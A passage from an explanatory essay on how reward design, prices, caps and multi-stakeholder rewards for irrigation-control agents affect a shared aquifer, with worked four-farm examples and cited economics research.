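Maximizing the sum gives all the water to the farm that uses it best. Maximizing the minimum gives two thirds of it to the farm that uses it worst, and the total falls by two thirds. Maximizing the product gives a result in between, because the product is zero if any farm gets nothing. Real crops have diminishing returns, so maximizing the sum would seldom leave two farms without water, but the three rewards would still lead to different allocations.

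Wei and colleagues use a formula that covers all three:

group score = (w₁r₁^ρ + w₂r₂^ρ + w₃r₃^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here the *r*'s are the users' rewards and the *w*'s are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, ρ = 1 ranks plans by the sum of the rewards, ρ close to 0 ranks them by the product, and a very large negative ρ ranks them by the smallest reward. A designer can therefore set the compromise between total reward and equality by choosing ρ, but the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

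The choice also depends on whether the designer can compare users' benefits on the same scale. If the third farm's earnings are mistakenly entered in cents while the others' are in dollars, maximizing the sum gives all the water to the third farm, and maximizing the minimum gives it almost none. Maximizing the product still gives each farm 12 units, because multiplying one farm's earnings by 100 multiplies every plan's score by 100. This helps when users measure their benefits in different ways. However, the product requires an agreed zero point for each user, such as what a farm would earn without irrigation.

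Social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, provides no neutral way to do so. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: it follows any unanimous preference, it compares two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person's preferences always decide the result. The theorem doesn't apply to the sum, product and minimum because they use amounts instead of rankings. But the sum and the minimum need amounts that are comparable between users, and the product needs the agreed zero points.

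It may be better to keep a separate score for each objective than to fix a combined reward in advance. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that do this. The program works out a set of plans that contains the best one for any weights people might choose, and leaves the choice to them. Switching between any two of the three divisions in the table would make at least one farm worse off, so a program could present all three, but the farms would still need some way to choose.

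Rădulescu and colleagues also distinguish users who care about the average result from those who care about each result. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and one plan earns a farm 50 in wet years and 10 in dry years, while another earns it 25 every year. The first plan has the higher average, but a farm that goes bankrupt if it earns less than 20 in any year needs the second.

### Who is missing from the sum?

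A reward for everyone's welfare covers only those whose benefit the designer has included. In the pool game, all the players were present, and the allocator could see what each one earned. An aquifer also affects people and places that have no account in the system.

Future users are the most obvious omission. An allocator that maximizes this year's total profit ignores them, as the wheat agent does. Including later years helps, but how much those users count then depends on the discount rate. Maximizing the smallest yearly profit instead of the sum can go too far in the other direction. If an aquifer holds 1,000 units and gets no recharge, an equal share is 10 units a year for a century or 1 unit a year for a thousand years. With no end date, the share is zero, so nobody may ever use the water.

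Downstream users are easy to leave out of the reward because they don't pump from the aquifer. In Kansas, the Quivira refuge depends on a creek that upstream wells deplete, and a reward that adds up the well owners' profits would omit the refuge.

An ecosystem earns nothing and can't report a preference, so somebody has to choose how much weight to give it. If the weight is a price, the allocator can still divert the stream's water to a sufficiently profitable crop. The designer can instead require a minimum flow that the allocator must maintain however profitable the crop is. The designer still has to choose that minimum, but hydrologists can measure whether the stream meets it.

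### Why users might misreport

An allocator that relies on users' own figures gives them a reason to misreport, and the reward determines whether they gain by overstating or understating what they earn per unit of water. If the allocator maximizes the sum, farms gain by overstating. The second farm can claim that a unit earns it 7 instead of 3. It then gets all 36 units and earns 108, and the group's true total falls from 216 to 108. If the allocator maximizes the minimum, farms gain by understating. The first farm can claim to earn 3 per unit instead of 6, which raises its water from 4 units to 7.2 and its real earnings from 24 to 43.2.

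Neither lie works under the product, because the division doesn't depend on what a unit earns. But a farm gets 16 units of water instead of 12 if it falsely claims that its first 6 units earn nothing, and 18 if it registers as two farms.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a rule picks one of three or more options from people's rankings without using chance, and every option can win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

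Payments can partly solve the problem of false reports. Under a method named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, each user pays for the loss its presence causes the others, calculated from the others' reports. The second farm would then pay 216 for water worth 108 to it, so it would lose money by lying. This is close to the difference reward, with the neighbours' loss charged to the farm. But farmers would have to accept large payments for water they now pump for free, and groups of them could still gain by coordinating their reports.

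Users can also manipulate measurements, though these are harder to fake than claims. The Kansas farmers who kept watering bare corn stalks in the hope of a larger future allocation were in effect using their meter readings to overstate their need.

### Why would an owner choose such an agent?

A farmer who buys a controller pays for it and receives only his own farm's profit. In the four-farm example, suppose three farms maximize this year's profit and the fourth installs an agent that pumps the social planner's 6.1 units instead of 9. In the first year the fourth farm earns about 36.3 instead of 40.5, about a tenth less. The water left in the ground saves each neighbour about 0.16 the next year and the fourth farm about 0.11, so most of the benefit goes to the neighbours.

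An owner does best when the neighbours' agents are considerate and his own is not, so each owner has a reason to reduce the weight his agent gives to others' welfare. The experiments are consistent with this. The less selfish robot collected fewer batteries. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", and guilt alone produced cooperation only when nearly every agent in the group had it.

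Some owners might still accept an agent rewarded for everyone's welfare. A water district or cooperative that runs all the controllers over an aquifer receives the combined benefits and losses, so it suits them to reward the agents for the combined result. A company that owns most of the land is in a similar position. Separate owners could also agree to install such agents once enough owners have signed up, as the producers in West Basin did when they agreed to cut pumping.

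An agreement among owners to reward their agents for everyone's welfare would be hard to check. A neighbour can't see how much weight someone else's software gives to other people's welfare, and the owner can change that weight overnight. Pumping is easier to check because it shows on a meter, so the owners would probably end up promising one another to limit pumping and leaving each agent's reward to its owner.

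## How do the three remedies compare on the same aquifer?

Any of the three remedies can go wrong, because a designer may choose the wrong penalty, an authority may set a cap too high, and an owner may change his agent's reward. The example of the four farms illustrates the effects of these mistakes with invented figures, so the depths and years below are not forecasts for any real aquifer. As before, the water starts 20 metres down, recharge is 20 units a year, the floor is at 80 metres, and the social planner lets the water settle at 50 metres.

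### A penalty on each agent's own effect

Suppose each agent maximizes this year's profit minus a penalty for its own effect on the water level. A unit of water pumped lowers the level by an eighth of a metre, so a penalty of 20 per metre works like a price of 2.5 per unit. At a price *p*, each farm pumps until 10 − w − 0.05·D = p. The decline stops when each farm pumps 5 units, which gives

long-run depth = 100 − 20p

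The aquifer empties at prices below 1. A price of 2.5 leads to the planner's 50 metres, and a price of 4 prevents any decline. The price doesn't have to follow the shadow price exactly each year. With a constant price of 2.5, each farm pumps 6.5 units in the first year instead of the planner's 6.1, and the present value of its profits before the penalty is about 661, compared with the planner's 662.

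A farm's earnings depend on whether it actually pays the penalty. If a water agency collects 2.5 per unit and keeps the money, each farm has 21.1 left in the first year and 12.5 in the long run, which is less than the 17.5 it would earn over an empty aquifer. A fixed refund would solve this without weakening the incentive to pump less. If the penalty exists only in the agent's score, the owner keeps the full 37.4 in the first year but could earn 40.5 by deleting the penalty.

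Here too, a tolerance for small impacts can exempt everyone. Each unrestrained farm lowers the water by 1.125 metres in the first year, so a penalty that starts at 1.2 metres restrains nobody. A penalty that starts at 1 metre could hold each farm to 8 units, but it would make a difference for only about 13 years. By then the water would be 40 metres down, and the farms would pump no more than 8 units anyway.

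The price also has to change if more farms arrive. With six farms and a price of 2.5, the water level falls toward 83 metres and reaches the floor in about 77 years. A price of about 4.2 would stop it at 50 metres. A planner who counted only the six farms' profits would also drain the aquifer. The long-run harm from one more unit is still 2.5, because the farms together lift the same 20 units a year, but each farm now gets less water and values it more. A price can therefore be right for the farms' profits and still leave no reserve against drought.

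### A cap on total pumping

A total cap of 20 units stops the decline at once if every farm obeys it. A capped farm earns less than an unregulated one for about 11 years and more afterwards. Its total earnings take about 24 years to catch up, or about 34 years at a discount rate of 5 percent. A farmer close to retirement could therefore lose money under a cap that benefits the farm in the long run.

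If three farms keep to 5 units and the fourth pumps whatever maximizes its yearly profit, the water still reaches the floor, but it takes about 222 years. If two farms maximize their yearly profit and the other two keep to 5 units, it takes about 110 years.

With a price of 2.5 and one exempt farm, the water settles at a depth of 62.5 metres because the other three farms pump less as it gets deeper. Capped farms have no reason to pump less than their 5 units. But the price's advantage takes about 110 years to appear. Until then, the water is shallower under the cap with one exempt farm.

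A cap that is 10 percent too high lets the farms pump 22 units, and the water falls by 0.25 metres a year until someone revises the limit. The same thing happens if the cap is 20 but recharge is actually 18. With a price of 2.5, the same error about recharge makes the water settle at a depth of 60 metres instead of 50, because the farms pump less as lifting water gets more expensive.

Newcomers are a bigger problem for a badly written cap than for a price. If the authorities allow 5 units per farm instead of 20 in total, six farms pump 30 units and reach the floor in 48 years. Under a total cap of 20, newcomers change only how much each farm receives.

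### A reward that counts the neighbours

Now suppose the agents plan over all future years at a discount rate of 5 percent, and each gives its neighbours' profits a weight θ. An agent with θ = 0 counts only its own quarter of the shadow price, and one with θ = 1 counts all of it. The water settles at

long-run depth = 87.5 − 37.5θ

The weight must be above 0.2 to keep the water from falling to the floor. At 0.5 the water settles at about 69 metres, and at 1 it settles at the planner's level of 50 metres.

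With full weight on everyone but a discount rate *r*, the formula is

long-run depth = 100 − 2.5/r

At a discount rate of 8 percent (r = 0.08), the water again settles at about 69 metres, so a modest change in patience does as much damage as halving the concern for others. Above 12.5 percent, the aquifer empties even though the reward counts every farm.

The GPT agents that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested drained their reserve about as far as selfish users with a discount factor between 0.91 and 0.92 would. With the same discount factor applied yearly, farm agents that gave their neighbours' interests full weight would let the water sink to between 71 and 75 metres. The comparison is loose because a round in the energy experiment represented a day rather than a year.

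### When does a price fail more cheaply than a cap?

A considerate agent in effect charges itself for the harm it does, so a shared reward works like a price. An outside rule can be either a price or a cap. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which one a regulator should choose when it doesn't know everyone's costs. With perfect knowledge, the choice makes no difference. In the four-farm example, a price of 4 and a cap of 20 units both hold the water at 20 metres.

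With imperfect knowledge, each leads to a different mistake. A price fixes what the last unit costs and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. Weitzman's approximate formula for the expected advantage of a price is

advantage of a price = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

For groundwater, the good being produced is water left in the ground. C″ is how quickly the cost of saving another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating that cost. B″ is how quickly the benefit of saving another unit changes, and is negative when that benefit shrinks as more is saved. A cap is better only if the benefit of saving another unit falls faster than the cost rises.

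Suppose the water is at 50 metres and a farm's first unit is worth either 9 or 11 this year, with equal probability, instead of 10. Under a price of 2.5, the farm pumps 4 units in the bad year and 6 in the good year, which is very close to what the planner would want. A cap of 5 makes it pump too little in the good year, and an order to pump exactly 5 would also make it pump too much in the bad year. σ² and C″ are both 1, and B″ is close to zero because one year's pumping hardly changes the value of the stock. The formula therefore gives the price an advantage of 0.5 per farm per year, about 2 percent of the farm's profit.

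The answer changes if serious damage begins at a certain depth. Suppose seawater enters the aquifer once the water is 55 metres down, and the first unit's value stays at 11. Under the same price, the water passes 55 metres in a little over 11 years, while a cap of 20 units keeps it at 50 metres. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight might attract the cheapest planes, but it could also attract too few, which would be disastrous. He also suspects that prices can be a disastrous choice more often than caps can.

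The choice between a tax and a cap also depends on how long mistakes last, and water pumped by mistake this year is still missing next year. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, studied pollution that builds up in a similar way. Earlier work they review found that slower decay and giving more weight to the future both favour quotas, and in their own simulations a larger existing stock of pollution did too. By analogy, the case for a cap gets stronger as an aquifer empties. Still, they found taxes better for greenhouse gases over a range of plausible damage estimates, so lasting effects alone don't make a cap the better choice.

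The regulator also has to estimate how much of the resource is left. *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas* (Hannesson and Kennedy, 2005) found that in simulated fisheries, fees did better when fish numbers varied and estimates of them were imprecise, but quotas could do better when fish prices or the availability of fish were uncertain. The pattern is much the same for the four farms, where a price works better when the estimate of recharge is wrong and a cap protects the stock better when crop prices rise.

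The case for a price is stronger when there are many farms and their circumstances differ, because a single price moves water towards the farms that value it most. The case is weaker, as Weitzman notes, when measuring an exact amount is expensive but a pass-or-fail check is cheap. Punjab's planting-date rule relies on a check of this kind.

Weitzman's comparison of prices and caps assumes that mistakes last for a while. If regulators could adjust a price or cap continually and producers responded immediately, the choice between them would hardly matter. Software could bring irrigation closer to these conditions, since an agency could send a new price to every controller each morning. But this would work only with controllers designed to respond to the price.

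### The same comparison on a real aquifer

The four farms are identical and draw from one evenly filled basin, which favours uniform rules. *Efficiency of Viable Groundwater Management Policies* (Guilfoos, Khanna and Peterson, 2016) compared such rules in a model of the Ogallala aquifer under northwest Kansas. The researchers divided the aquifer into 8,457 cells, each with its own depth and recharge, with water flowing slowly between them. The simulated farmers considered only the current year. For each type of policy, the researchers sought the version that most increased the present value of farmers' earnings over 90 years, at a discount rate of 3 percent.

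The best flat tax added 547 percent to the cost of pumping and raised total earnings by only 1.02 percent, even though farmers got the revenue back. The tax had to be that high because farmers' demand for water responded little to its price. Letting the tax change over time increased the gain to 1.06 percent, according to the published version. The best uniform cut in water rights was 2 percent, and it raised earnings by practically nothing, partly because many farmers already pumped less than their rights allowed.

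Individual farmers' results varied widely around these averages. The farmers who gained most from the flat tax were mainly those whose wells would otherwise have run dry, and one gained more than 700 percent. The median farmer lost 0.23 percent, so a majority would probably vote against the tax. For most farmers, the flat tax saved either too much water or too little.

When the simulated farmers could trade the amount of water used under the flat tax, the total gain was 0.99 percent, slightly less than under the tax. Trading moved water each year to the places where it was worth most, and some of those places then ran dry sooner. Local policies did better, which is consistent with the case for managing small clusters of wells. The study counts only farmers' earnings, so a policy that shows no gain might still protect a stream.

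### Using more than one remedy

A regulator doesn't have to choose between a price and a cap. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, Weitzman (1978) proved that, under certain simplifying assumptions, the best reward for each producer contains both:

reward = price × amount − (q/2) × (amount − target)² + a constant

When q is zero, this scheme is a pure price, and when q is very large, it is a fixed quota. If the producers' uncertainties are unrelated, q should equal the curvature of the benefits, so a regulator should enforce the target more strictly where a small error does serious harm.

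A designer can put this formula straight into an agent's reward. In the earlier example with the water at 50 metres, suppose the agent pays 2.5 per unit and also loses ½ × (w − 5)², which sets q to 1. It then pumps 4.5 units in the bad year and 5.5 in the good one, halfway between what it would pump under the price alone and under the quota alone. Near the depth at which seawater enters, a larger q would keep pumping closer to 5 units.

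A cap with tradable allowances is a simpler combination. Suppose the water is at 20 metres and the first unit is worth 11 on two farms and 9 on the other two. Each farm receives an allowance of 5 units. The first two farms each buy one unit from the other two at a price of 4, and the four farms together earn 2 more a year than they would without trading. Total pumping stays at 20 units, and no farm has to tell the regulator what its crops are worth. On a real aquifer, the Kansas results suggest limiting trades to nearby wells and reducing allowances where the water is running out.

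The authority can also sell a little water above the cap at a high price. If each extra unit costs 6, no farm buys any in an ordinary year with the water at 20 metres, because another unit is worth only 4. If a drought raised that value to 7, each farm would buy one unit and the water would fall by half a metre. This keeps a drought from ruining the farms, but the authority has to recover that water later.

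Colorado's San Luis Valley is trying to combine a cap with a fee. According to Coyote Gulch's *Judge ends trial with exhortation to move forward* (2026), the plan for one part of the valley limits groundwater pumping to the natural surface water that flows in, measured as a five-year running average. It also sets a "depletion fee" of $500 per acre-foot; the earlier fee was $150. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes the water district's general manager calling the new plan "draconian". Growers and officials argued over the plan in a month-long trial that ended in July 2026. *A Colorado Water Trial Could Decide the Future of an Agricultural Valley* (Payne, 2026) reports that the plan could restore the aquifer, but at a steep cost to farmers.

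Tying the cap to measured recharge corrects one of the main weaknesses of a fixed cap. If recharge in the four-farm example fell permanently from 20 units to 18, the water level would drop 0.25 metres every year under a fixed cap of 20. With a cap equal to the average recharge of the previous five years, it would drop 0.75 metres in total and then hold steady.

Adding a fee to the cap may do less than it appears to. At 20 metres, a farm that pays a fee of 2.5 per unit still wants 6.5 units, so a cap of 5 already limits its pumping. The farm pays 12.5 a year in fees, and no water is saved. The fee would matter in a year of poor crop prices. If the first unit of water were worth only 8, the fee would reduce pumping to 4.5 units, and the aquifer would gain a little.

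A price can also depend on the water level. Suppose the price starts at 2.5 and rises by 0.1 for every metre the water sinks below a depth of 50 metres. With four farms, this changes nothing in the long run. With six, the water settles at a depth of about 61 metres instead of falling to the floor, even if the authority doesn't notice the new farms.

Where wells have no meters, Hansen, Jensen and Amundsen propose taxing each user on the group's total extraction. In the four-farm example, the authorities could charge every farm 20 for each metre the water falls, which comes to 2.5 for each unit that anyone pumps. Each farm then has the same incentive to save a unit as it would under a fee on its own metered pumping, but it also pays for its neighbours' pumping and for dry weather. In the first year the water would fall by 0.75 metres and each farm would owe 15, so the authorities would have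 to pay most of that back as a fixed credit.

A shared reward is best suited to setting the cap or price. A district could decide how much water should remain by using a model whose reward includes the interests of farms, later users and streams. It could then enforce the resulting cap or price at the wells, and the farm agents could still maximize only their own rewards.

The table compares the remedies when used alone.

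| Remedy | Information needed | Who must comply | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty (a price per unit) | The future harm from one more unit, and how much each agent pumps | Owners, who must leave the penalty in place; one exempt farm moves the long-run level from 50 to 62.5 metres | More farms or higher crop prices push the water deeper; a tolerance can exempt everyone | The water falls faster than planned while every agent takes its penalty into account |
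| Outside rule (a cap on the total) | Recharge, and how much each well pumps | Everyone with a well; one free farm eventually empties the aquifer | The limit is too high, or some wells escape it | The water keeps falling although the meters show that everyone is complying |
| Multi-stakeholder reward | Everyone's gains and losses, now and later, and the discount rate | Owners, who must keep the weight on others high | The weight is too low, the agent is too impatient, or the reward leaves someone out | Agents score well while pumping more than the plan; harm to anyone left out of the reward shows only if someone measures it separately |
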